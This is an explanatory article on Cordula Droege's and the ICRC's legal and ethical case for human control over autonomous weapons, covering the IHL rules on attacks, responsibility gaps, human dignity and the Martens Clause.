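# Cordula Droege's legal and ethical arguments for human control over the use of force

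## Cordula Droege, the Red Cross and autonomous weapons

Cordula Droege is an international lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organization that works to protect people in armed conflict. She was the ICRC's chief legal officer for years and is now its Director of International Law, Movement and Partnerships. She argues that people must keep control over decisions to use force in war, and that states should adopt a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it.

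Droege's field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and custom. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precautions in attack, parties must verify targets, minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a weapons review before any fighting, in which a state assesses whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

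Droege worked on human rights before she joined the ICRC in 2005, according to Just Security's *Cordula Droege*. She had worked at the Max Planck Institute for International Law, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Commission of Jurists. At the ICRC she headed the legal advisers to operations and served as chief of staff to the president. By mid-2020, when the women lawyers' network Atlas posted its profile, *Cordula Droege*, she was chief legal officer and head of the legal division. That job included advocacy for humanitarian disarmament, which means banning or restricting weapons because of the suffering they cause. According to the ICRC's *Cordula Droege*, her present post also covers policy, archives and cooperation with the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement.

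Droege's duties have long included developing IHL as well as upholding it, which explains why a Red Cross lawyer campaigns for a treaty. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes the institution as "a neutral, impartial and independent humanitarian organization". It has a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL, but only states can make treaties. Its lawyers can interpret the existing rules, point out where they fall short and try to persuade governments to add to them.

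### What she has said herself

The earliest of Droege's three main statements on autonomous weapons is a podcast interview with the legal scholar Eve Massingham, Law and the Future of War's *The ICRC's perspective on new technology and international humanitarian law*. They discussed autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, cyber operations and the importance of weapons reviews, then humanitarian uses of technology such as biometric data. The interview dates from early March 2021, since the following episode, Goodpods' *Metaphors and cyberspace* (2021), came out on 17 March, and the series appeared fortnightly, according to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War*.

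Droege addressed the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, at an open debate on artificial intelligence (AI) and international peace and security. The debate opened on 24 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and the United Nations video of the resumed meeting is from the next day. Speaking as chief legal officer in *UN Security Council*, she described the military uses of AI that worry the ICRC, disputed the claim that new weapons make war more humane, and asked states for a treaty on AWS and a "human-centered approach" to military AI.

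On 15 October 2026, Droege returned to the subject on the ICRC's law and policy blog. In *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*, she called on states to establish rules on autonomous weapons (Droege, 2026).

In a Bluesky post on 27 September 2025, Droege also warned against letting "algorithms replace human judgment and control in life and death decisions". In another, on 12 June 2026, she wrote that under IHL "humans remain accountable". The second post opens with a sentence about an arms race in military technology that also opens the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, so some of the wording she posts under her own name is the institution's.

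The fullest legal treatment is also institutional. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* is an ICRC position paper from October 2025, when Droege led the legal division, but it does not carry her name. She recommended it when she shared it on 14 October 2025, describing it as examining how IHL applies to AWS and why existing law "does not hold all the answers". This is good evidence that she accepts its general conclusion, but weaker evidence that she would defend each step of the reasoning in the same terms, so the detailed arguments are best credited to the ICRC.

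### How an autonomous weapon works

Under the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system, a person first activates the weapon by arming a mine, launching a drone or switching a gun to automatic mode. Sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. A mechanism or software compares the readings with a target profile, which is a generalized pattern such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature. If they match, the weapon applies force without anyone having to approve that particular strike.

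Because the target profile describes a type of object, the user does not choose the individual object to be struck. Suppose a unit releases an armed drone over a valley for six hours, with a profile that fits the heat signature of a tank. The unit has chosen only the type of target, the area and the period. The drone might strike in the first ten minutes or in the sixth hour, on an empty hillside or beside a farmhouse that a family has just entered, and it might hit a tractor with a hot engine instead of a tank. A gunner who fires at a tank in her sights knows what she is shooting at, where it is and when the shell will arrive. She can be wrong about any of this, but she is judging one target in front of her, whereas the drone's users have to judge in advance every strike that their settings make possible.

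They can narrow the range of outcomes with a smaller area, a shorter period or a stricter profile. According to the ICRC, the profile may still fit things that are not military objectives, the sensor may misread its surroundings, the software or fuse may fail, or the strike may miss. In war, an enemy will also try to hack or deceive the system, which makes an AWS inherently less reliable than in peacetime.

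All of this matters for human control, which is the ability of the people using a weapon to understand, predict and limit what it does, and to judge whether its strikes are lawful. They can lose that control even if the machine has no will of its own. Some proponents of autonomous weapons say the weapon makes a "decision"; the ICRC replies that a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack. But that person does not know which particular strike will follow.

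Weapons that work this way are already in service. According to the ICRC, they include mines, sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions, close-in weapon systems and active protection systems, or at least those that can operate this way.

| Weapon | What the user does | What typically triggers the strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure mine | Lays and arms it | The weight of a person or vehicle |
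| Sensor-fused munition | Fires it over an area | The heat or radar signature of a vehicle |
| Loitering munition, in some modes | Launches it to circle over an area | A signal or shape that fits the profile, such as radar emissions |
| Close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun often mounted on ships | Switches it to automatic mode | The speed and course of an incoming missile |
| Active protection system, mounted on armoured vehicles | Switches it on | An approaching rocket or missile |

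The ICRC defines an AWS by what happens between activation and strike, whatever technology is used, so a weapon can qualify without AI. A pressure mine has no software, but it qualifies because it senses weight, compares it with a threshold and explodes. A drone that uses advanced AI to steer around obstacles is not an AWS if a person selects the target, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target its operator has already chosen. A ship's defensive gun is an AWS because it can fire without waiting for its operator, even when the operator is watching and can stop it.

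This broad definition covers both a ship's last defence against missiles and a drone that targets people. Few governments would give up the former, so the ICRC does not ask for a ban on all AWS. It would prohibit unpredictable AWS, whose functioning and effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and anti-personnel AWS, which target people directly. It would restrict the rest. Because the definition is broad, a state also cannot escape the argument by removing the AI label from a weapon that still strikes without anyone choosing the target.

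AI still makes a practical difference, and AI is the main subject of Droege's Security Council statement. The user of a mine knows what the mechanism responds to, but with some machine-learning systems, nobody can fully explain why a given set of readings produces a match. In some designs, the system's functioning can also change after activation. The user is then uncertain about the weapon as well as the surroundings.

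Armed forces have so far kept most AWS within fairly tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of these weapons stay fixed in one place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. Droege is therefore less concerned about established defensive systems than about a trend towards AI in targeting, swarms, offensive weapons and a wider range of targets, which the ICRC expects to erode the existing limits.

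The trend appears to have reached the battlefield. Laurent Gisel, one of Droege's ICRC colleagues, said in August 2026 that armed forces were already using AWS in "broader environments", with more risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area his side had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that autonomous machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

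He calls the Bakhmut attack probably the first time that autonomous drones killed humans. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, so such weapons have been killing people for as long as armies have laid mines. The account of how the drones chose their targets comes from a manufacturer, who has a commercial reason to present his product as fully autonomous. If the account is accurate, the attack fits the ICRC's definition at every step and goes well beyond the cautious use of guns to shoot down missiles at sea.

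### Three military uses of AI

Droege told the Security Council that three applications of AI pose significant risks, the first being autonomous weapons. She conceded that AI-enabled weapons appeal to militaries because they can search for and attack targets where communications do not work. A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, is of little use once the enemy has jammed the link to its pilot. But when a weapon operates without communications, no one can call off the strike. Droege objected that AI makes it more likely that users will be unable to understand, predict and control a weapon, and in her view such a weapon would be indiscriminate and unlawful.

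Droege also warned that using AI in cyber operations to find and exploit weaknesses in an adversary's computer systems raises the risk of indiscriminate attacks, incidental damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation. Military and civilian networks are often connected, so an attack on one can spread to the other.

Human control is hardest to preserve in the remaining application, the decision-support system. This software can combine and analyse large amounts of data from many sources in seconds, then recommend targets or other actions to a person, who makes the decision. Droege worried that its speed and scale, made worse by automation bias, "might lead to simple rubber-stamping by the human user". Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it.

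This could easily happen to a conscientious officer. If a system sends her sixty proposed targets an hour, she has one minute for each. That is enough to see that the location and the stated reason look plausible, but not to check the video and intercepted messages behind them. After the first few hundred proposals seem sound, she comes to expect that the next one will be too. If she rejects a proposal, she may have to justify the delay to her commander, while an approval takes one click and raises no questions. She formally makes every decision, but she exercises so little judgement that by the end of the day the software has in effect determined which buildings are military objectives.

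Droege said only that this "might" happen, and she gave the Council no study or incident to show how often it does. A reasonable counterargument is that software that sorts a day's intelligence in seconds could leave the officer more time for the difficult targets, and that human analysts working without it also get tired and defer to their superiors. The system supports judgement if commanders use the saved time for checking, but if they use it to strike more targets, the pressure Droege described returns, even if the software is good. The ICRC adds that the systems are unreliable and unpredictable, which makes uncritical approval more dangerous.

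Detention raises the same difficulty, because a system can recommend whom to detain as well as whom to attack. Droege spoke of a "Kafkaesque scenario" in which algorithms make detention decisions. On 13 November 2025 she wrote that such uses of AI were "no longer a distant prospect" and had to remain human-centred to comply with international humanitarian law.

The ICRC holds that a decision-support system that feeds a weapon does not make the weapon an AWS as long as a human makes the decisions. This distinction is sensible on paper, but it permits the case of the officer with sixty targets an hour. A treaty limited to AWS would not cover her. Droege's other request to the Council would, because she asked states to preserve human control and judgement in all decisions that put the life and dignity of people in armed conflict at risk.

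## The argument from the rules on attacks

Droege warned the Security Council that AI makes users more likely to lose control of a weapon, and that losing control makes the weapon indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Her claim does not cover weapons that contain AI but remain under their users' control. Her speech was short and left out the intermediate legal steps, which the ICRC's position paper of October 2025 supplies.

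Lawyers apply the word "indiscriminate" to both weapons and attacks, but the tests differ. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in the normal circumstances of its use, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. IHL prohibits any use of such a weapon. An attack with a lawful weapon can still be indiscriminate if someone uses the weapon in the wrong place or way. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who sets an AWS to strike a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could also be expected to trigger it. That attack would be indiscriminate, although the same weapon might be lawful in a desert with no civilian traffic. An attack is also indiscriminate if the commander activates the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.

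The ICRC considers unpredictable AWS indiscriminate "by nature" because using one is "tantamount to blind firing". It is referring to opaque and self-changing machine-learning systems, and to complex swarms whose joint behaviour users can describe only in terms of probabilities. The paper's wording is more cautious than Droege's. It describes opacity as "potentially" making a weapon indiscriminate, and concludes that weapons that learn or swarm in this way would "likely" be indiscriminate.

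However, people may be able to predict a weapon's behaviour without being able to explain it. Suppose nobody can say why an image classifier identifies one shape as a tank and another as a lorry, but it confused them only four times in ten thousand trials. Its user can predict its behaviour well in conditions like those of the trials. In its submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and a record like this might meet that standard.

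The argument for also requiring users to understand how a weapon works is that conditions in war will differ from those in the trials. The ICRC draws a comparison with precision-guided munitions, which are not AWS. A user who knows that a bomb follows a laser can work out that smoke will defeat it, and one who knows that it relies on GPS can allow for false signals. An error rate alone does not help a user anticipate such problems when the enemy does something new.

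Even so, it is hard to say which weapons are too unpredictable to use. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a spectrum, and that no weapon an army would field is at either end. They add that a highly unpredictable system with negligible impact might be acceptable. The ICRC's proposed ban requires only that users understand a weapon "sufficiently", so somebody still has to decide how much understanding is sufficient.

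### Judging every strike in advance

Most AWS, including those already in service, are not unpredictable in this sense, so for them the argument has to rest on the rules on particular attacks. Its first premise is that IHL binds people. States and armed groups are abstract entities that can act only through human beings, and Additional Protocol I expressly addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can measure, sort and compare for these people, but they must determine whether the attack is lawful.

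They also have to judge in context whether a target is lawful, since a building or person that is a lawful target may become protected within hours. Users of an AWS have to make that judgement before activating it, for every strike it might then make. The ICRC adds that they must allow for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike.

Nobody can do this without tight limits on the mission's targets, area, duration, number of strikes and surroundings. On the ICRC's account, the limits it wants in a treaty are therefore largely what a careful commander would need to obey the existing rules.

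Much of the argument depends on what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which an AWS selects and engages a target as a separate attack, and holds that each begins when the system is activated. It cites the rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Some governments read the law differently. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) quote a 2019 working paper in which the United States took the view that activating a weapon system might not be an attack, and that firing it once might be only part of one.

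### Distinction: people and objects that change status

The rule of distinction protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects combatants who surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight. A soldier can gain or lose this protection in seconds. A soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may move much like one about to shoulder his rifle. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy line for help. Even governments disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France take as surrender and Canada and the United States take as a request to talk.

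Some of these are problems of perception, and better sensors and software could reduce them. The ICRC writes as if only humans could ever read such signs reliably, but that is a forecast about technology and may prove wrong. Another of its examples depends less on technology. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for his own profit remains protected, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he is taking part in hostilities and becomes a lawful target while he does so. His movements are the same in both cases. A soldier on the spot may not know his purpose either, but she can challenge him or wait, and in case of doubt she must presume he is a civilian.

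The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. An army that released them in swarms unable to recognize people who were surrendering or wounded might also breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. This is a strong argument for caution, but it does not show that every anti-personnel AWS is already illegal, which helps to explain why the ICRC wants a new prohibition.

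Some objects are easier cases. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature and usually remain so. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops to the front qualifies by use, and only while it is carrying them. An AWS built to find such lorries could easily strike one of the same shape full of fleeing families. The ICRC therefore wants to limit AWS to targets that are military objectives by nature. In August 2026 it was still asking states to add this limit, and the ban on anti-personnel AWS, to their draft text for a treaty.

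Some states accept much broader categories. Boulanin and colleagues describe the "kill box", an area of heavy fighting in which some forces presume that any person or object is a legitimate target. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes the attack near Bakhmut in similar terms. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes him as saying that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. On the ICRC's reading, the user would instead have to be satisfied that everything the drones might strike there was a lawful target, including any soldier who was trying to surrender.

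### Proportionality: a worked illustration

A strike can be unlawful even if the target is correctly identified. In a hypothetical case, a commander releases a munition that seeks armoured vehicles over 10 square kilometres for two hours. If the area is a square, a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cross its width of about 3.2 kilometres in a little over six minutes. The traffic the commander sees on her screen at activation could leave and be replaced many times before the munition switches off.

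The munition might strike a tank on an empty road, destroying a military objective without harming civilians, which is lawful. It might instead strike an identical tank beside a crowded market, where the attack may kill dozens of shoppers even though the target profile matches just as well and the weapon works as designed. Whether that harm is excessive depends on the military advantage, which also varies. A tank leading an assault on a town matters more than the same tank on its way to a repair depot. The commander must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of cutting a water main under the market.

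Now suppose that she releases twenty such munitions, and that each makes one strike with a 5% chance of causing excessive civilian harm. If the strikes are independent, the chance that none causes excessive harm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

The limits that the ICRC proposes directly reduce these figures. With five munitions instead of twenty, the chance of at least one bad strike falls to about 23%. If the commander uses all twenty but waits until the market has closed, and the risk of each strike falls to 1% as a result, the chance is about 18%. With both limits it is about 5%. Real strikes in one area would seldom be independent, because a single busy market day could make several of them go wrong. The chance of at least one bad strike would then be lower, but more of them would tend to go wrong together, and the expected number would still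 be one in twenty.

The rule of proportionality applies to each attack, so nineteen lawful strikes do not excuse an unlawful one, even if nineteen out of twenty is a good record. The average also obscures the differences between the strikes. The commander has in effect launched nineteen harmless strikes and one beside a market, without knowing which is which. If officers approved twenty strikes one at a time, each with a real 5% risk, the result would be the same 64%. But an officer who saw the market could refuse that strike and approve the rest, an opportunity the user of an AWS has given up.

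There is a legal argument for judging strikes by their average. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that commanders should assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole rather than from its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together. If an army sends loitering munitions against a set of radars to break an air-defence system, the value of each strike includes its contribution to that aim. But the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. An attack on twenty tanks in one formation might meet this test, while strikes on twenty unconnected tanks that happened to drive through the area in the same two hours would not.

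### Precautions: verifying the target and cancelling the strike

The duties to verify targets and to cancel an unlawful attack continue after launch. Commanders must do everything feasible to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would break the rules. In the illustration, the commander can study the area until she activates the munitions. If a school bus stops next to a tank eighty minutes later, somebody has to see it and be able to intervene.

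Nothing becomes apparent to a commander who is not watching, and it would be perverse if she could escape the duty that way. The ICRC prevents this by requiring commanders to gather information during the attack as far as is feasible. It also argues that choosing an AWS does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to step in, or makes it impossible to warn civilians, the commander may have to use a different one. A timer that switches the weapon off helps but does not fulfil the duty by itself.

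Some governments object that this would outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. They say the law requires only feasible precautions, and there may be none for a missile in flight. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone chose the missile's target shortly before it arrived, leaving little time for the facts to change, whereas the munitions in the illustration have two hours and no chosen target. The ICRC would also allow weapons that users cannot supervise, as long as they reliably destroy or disable themselves. The remaining dispute is whether the duty to cancel an attack implies a duty to keep the ability to cancel it. The ICRC and a number of states think that AWS must have that ability by design where possible. Others think this should depend on the circumstances.

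### What a commander can reasonably expect

One objection to the ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" comply with IHL is that no weapon could meet it. Shells go astray, and civilians walk into streets that were empty a minute earlier. The legality of a strike depends on the harm a commander could reasonably expect from the information available to her, and a bad outcome does not by itself make her a criminal. If each strike carried a 5% risk of excessive harm, she might honestly say that she did not expect such harm from any of them.

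The ICRC's own qualification partly answers this, because she has to account for reasonably foreseeable changes, and a market that opens every Tuesday is foreseeable. She also chose the area, the hours and the number of munitions in a single decision. A reasonable person making that decision would expect it to go wrong somewhere, even if they couldn't say where.

This reply faces a difficulty, because if each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC maintains, the legal question seems to concern the 5% risk from each strike rather than the 64% risk across all twenty. The ICRC can respond that all twenty attacks begin with the same human act, so the person who performs it must be satisfied about all of them. That is plausible, but it depends on the disputed view of when an attack begins, and no rule states how likely harm must be before a commander "expects" it. The law is less settled than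 the ICRC's confident phrasing suggests. In July 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research published 43 combat scenarios to help governments work through such questions. Puscas (2026) explains in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that the collection deliberately gives no answers.

### Whether programming is a form of control

A different objection accepts that humans must keep control but denies that an AWS takes it away. It appears in *Autonomous control is human control*, a guest post on the ICRC's blog that grew out of a 2018 workshop and does not represent ICRC policy. The post argues that people write the software that determines when the weapon attacks, so the choice is between a decision someone makes live and a decision process people defined earlier. An operator who activates an AWS is still deciding, even if the decision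 is broader and more like a policy.

The ICRC agrees that a human always decides to launch, but it would reply that the people who wrote the software were not judging this particular attack. A programmer can specify years in advance what a tank looks like, but she cannot know whether a market will be open nearby on the day of the attack, or how much a particular tank will then be worth to the enemy. The user has to supply those facts through the limits she sets. Programming and settings together may amount to adequate control when the limits are tight, as with a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading straight for the ship. With looser limits, the weapon's programmed policy also applies to cases that nobody has considered.

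Learning systems make the objection even harder to sustain. One reader of the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learned after they had finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to constrain the learning in advance, though it was an open question whether they must foresee each new behaviour or only keep behaviour within safe bounds. The ICRC regards weapons that change their targeting during an attack as a leading candidate for prohibition.

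The two sides are closer in practice than in theory, because according to the post, too, forces should use autonomy only where they can show that it respects the law, which will sometimes require close human involvement. They disagree about whether that involvement is ever required for its own sake. Boulanin and colleagues trace the disagreement to two readings of IHL. Under the first, the law regulates effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, and the need for human judgement shrinks as technology improves. Under the second, the law requires people to weigh civilian lives against military advantage themselves, however good the machines become.

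Official language has not resolved this. In 2019 the CCW's expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but who answers for an unlawful strike is a separate question from who must make the judgement. "Meaningful human control" is also vague. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how people across the whole range of opinion adopted the phrase after the British organization Article 36 had argued for such control over individual attacks. Someone who considers programming a form of control can use the phrase without accepting that humans must control individual attacks.

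### The frightened soldier

Perhaps the hardest objection for Droege is that machines might follow the rules on attacks better than people do. A soldier under fire is tired and afraid, sees badly in the dark and may want revenge. Russia argued in 2020 that autonomous weapons remove such human risks and so make unintended attacks on civilians less likely. The United States and the United Kingdom have pointed to air defence, where a machine may sometimes be better placed than a person to take precautions. Droege's answer to the Council was chiefly that promoters of new weapons have always promised more humane wars.

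The legal argument is a more direct answer. Better recognition is a reason to give soldiers better tools, and the ICRC itself accepts that software that helps people decide can reduce harm to civilians. But better recognition does not justify removing the person from the decision, because recognizing a target is only part of the task. In the example of the tank beside the market, the munition recognized the tank perfectly, but someone still had to judge the risk to civilians in the market.

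That reply works when there is time and a working radio link. When the enemy has jammed communications, the realistic alternative to an AWS may be an artillery barrage on the same grid square, and the barrage could kill more people. The duty to choose the means of attack that minimizes civilian harm could then favour the AWS. Someone who reads IHL as a law of effects would accept that result if the evidence were good. The ICRC could also accept it for tanks in an area without civilians. Near the market, it would refuse both the barrage and the munitions if either was likely to cause excessive harm, and the commander would have to wait, find another way to stop the tank or let it go.

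## The argument from responsibility and human dignity

Droege (2026) posted in June that "humans remain accountable" under IHL, but she did not explain who would be accountable for an unlawful strike by an AWS. The ICRC's questions and answers on military AI, dated the day before, contain almost the same claim, that "humans – not machines – remain legally responsible" for decisions to use force.

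This correctly describes who has legal duties. Whether anyone will be held accountable for a particular strike is less certain and depends on the kind of legal responsibility involved.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation, whichever soldier was at fault. But there must still be a breach, and several rules on attacks depend on what the commander could reasonably expect, so a strike that goes wrong through an unforeseeable fault may break none of them. Also, few courts can hear a claim against a state without its consent.

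Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a commander can also be liable for crimes her forces commit. She is liable if she knew or should have known that they were committing war crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. "Should have known" makes this a demanding rule, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime, so if its operator has not committed one either, the commander is not liable under this rule.

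Individual criminal liability for the strike itself is the hardest to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Suppose that a munition built to find troop carriers destroys a bus and kills thirty passengers. The programmer who wrote the recognition software, the commander who ordered the attack and the operator who activated the munition all intended it to strike troop carriers, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that any of them intentionally directed an attack against civilians. The crime of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm would also be hard to prove, because none of them knew that the munition would strike a bus.

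Even knowing that something would probably go wrong may not be enough for criminal liability. The Rome Statute's general rule covers consequences that a person knows will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the Lubanga case in 2014, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges took this to mean virtual certainty. The commander who released twenty munitions near the market faced a 64% chance of at least one bad strike, which is well short of that. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in the Galić case in 2003, holding that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. A commander who knew of the 64% risk and did not care might meet that standard.

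The prosecutor also needs evidence. In its position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) warned that the users of an opaque system could not explain why it struck a particular person or object, making it harder to hold violators to account. In the case of the bus, the software may have misread the vehicle, somebody may have loaded the wrong target profile, or the enemy may have deceived the sensors. A different party would be to blame in each case, and investigators may be unable to tell which explanation is true.

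Critics of AWS call this problem the responsibility gap. Researchers at GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, say IHL cannot assign responsibility for an AWS's unlawful acts because no single actor understands or controls the system well enough to be culpable. This overstates the problem, since a state can be responsible even when no single person is culpable.

Individuals may also be accountable. Someone who activates a weapon without being able to foresee what it will strike is at fault whatever happens next. An officer who fires a mortar into a town with her eyes shut cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not know where the shell would land. On this view, the court should consider the choice to activate the weapon as well as the unintended strike. This is probably the best defence of Droege's claim that people remain accountable, and it fits the ICRC's view that such an attack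 is indiscriminate.

It does not cover a user who had good reason to trust the weapon. If the munition had passed thousands of trials and struck the bus because of a heat pattern that no tester had thought of, the operator did nothing wrong by relying on the trials. It also does not cover some careless users. An operator who skips a briefing and enters the wrong area may breach the duty to take precautions and face military discipline, but carelessness alone does not generally make her a war criminal under the Rome Statute.

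Many people may also share the fault. For example, an engineer might overlook one type of vehicle, a tester might approve a short trial, a manufacturer might exaggerate the results and a commander might ask no questions. Davit Khachatryan argues that responsibility must stay with human actors, including commanders and engineers. That aim is sensible, but a court cannot convict one person by combining the small faults of four.

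Even trusted weapons sometimes fail. When a guided bomb's fin jams and the bomb hits a school, often no one has committed a war crime. AWS could make such cases more common, because every copy of the software may repeat the same error and because AWS can strike the wrong target without malfunctioning. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that new rules must address more than individual human intent. A ban on unpredictable AWS would partly do this, since a state could break it by fielding such a weapon, even before the weapon hurt anyone.

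### Agency, responsibility and dignity

Droege's own remarks on ethics are brief. Besides her request to the Security Council about decisions that put "life and dignity" at risk, she said regulation must take account of ethical principles as well as IHL. She also quoted General Omar Bradley's 1948 description of the world as one of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". She did not define dignity or explain how a machine could violate it.

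The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 does not contain the argument either, because it expressly leaves accountability, ethics and the Martens Clause aside. The fullest version is in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which Neil Davison of the legal division prepared after a meeting with independent experts in Geneva. The ICRC built on that version in its 2021 position, which it adopted when Droege was chief legal officer. The reasoning below is the ICRC's, and Droege may not accept every step.

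The ICRC was most interested in objections that better technology would not remove. One concerns moral agency, the capacity to choose an act and intend it. The ICRC wants a direct link between the user's intention and the consequences of each attack, and does not think it is enough that people design, deploy and activate every AWS. The user of an AWS lacks this link because she chose only the type of target, unlike a gunner who aims at a particular tank.

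The ICRC argues that without that link, moral responsibility weakens even if a court can find someone to punish. It distinguishes the cause of a killing from the justification for it. If an anti-personnel drone kills a soldier, the cause is that he matched the target profile. A justification would have to explain why it was right to kill him in those circumstances, which nobody considered. A human sniper might have seen that he was bathing in a river and let him live, although the law allowed her to shoot. But people can also use this discretion to be cruel.

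People can lose their sense of responsibility even when they make the decision themselves. The ICRC uses the automation researcher Mary Cummings's term "moral buffer" to describe how an operator can treat a machine as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility to it. An officer who approves sixty proposed targets an hour is still legally accountable for all of them but may feel that she didn't choose them.

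The dignity argument is about the person under attack. According to the ICRC, it matters how someone dies, including how others reached the decision to kill him. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2016 that letting machines determine when to use force against people reduces them to objects, "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this view, even a combatant whom the enemy may lawfully kill is entitled to have a human being make the decision to kill him.

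Greater accuracy would not answer the argument. A weapon that struck only enemy combatants, and never one who was wounded or surrendering, would overcome the main legal difficulty of recognizing who may be attacked. But it would still kill people without anyone having decided to kill them in particular. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* makes a tactical choice to base its case for a ban more on dignity than on distinction, because dignity is less open to "technological fixes".

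In 2018 the ICRC wrote that concerns about responsibility and human dignity would "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. By 2021 it was asking states to prohibit them, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and soldiers who could no longer fight. At the time it knew of none in use apart from mines, but that assessment is out of date since the reported drone attack near Bakhmut. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, again calls for a ban.

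Dignity alone does not explain why the ban should cover only weapons that target people. An AWS that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, also without anyone deciding to kill those particular people. The ICRC wrote in 2018 that the ethical concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people. Its present proposal to allow some AWS against tanks is easier to defend as a compromise, since a tank is dangerous whoever is inside it.

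### The Martens Clause

The ICRC connects these ethical claims to law through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and is now in Additional Protocol I. In cases that treaties do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". At a minimum, the clause means that a state cannot assume a weapon is lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it.

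Lawyers disagree about whether the clause has any further legal effect. Some treat it as a binding test, under which a weapon contrary to humanity or public conscience would already be illegal. Others see it as an ethical guideline that may give states a reason to write new law but does not itself prohibit a weapon. The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement but does not settle it. Its case for a treaty works on either reading, but a claim that anti-personnel AWS are illegal today on ethical grounds alone would require the clause to be binding.

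A binding test would also require a way to find out what the public conscience dictates. More than 30 states had raised ethical concerns about AWS at CCW meetings by 2018, but opinion varied within and between countries. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, cited by the ICRC, 56% opposed AWS and 24% supported them. Opposition ranged from 31% in India to 69% in Russia, whose government has defended these weapons. It was 36% in China and 45% in the United States.

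The ICRC cautions that public opinion is not necessarily public conscience, and that people may have different weapons in mind when they answer surveys. Still, some surveys suggest that autonomy itself bothers people. In one from 2011, 81% rejected autonomous weapons and 53% rejected remotely controlled drones. Ilse Verdiesen came closer to testing the dignity argument in 2017, when she surveyed members of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry. Concern for human dignity was one of the main objections to AWS, even compared with human-operated drones that produced the same consequences, and both groups shared it to a similar degree. Many people evidently care how the decision to use force is made, but this does not prove that they are right.

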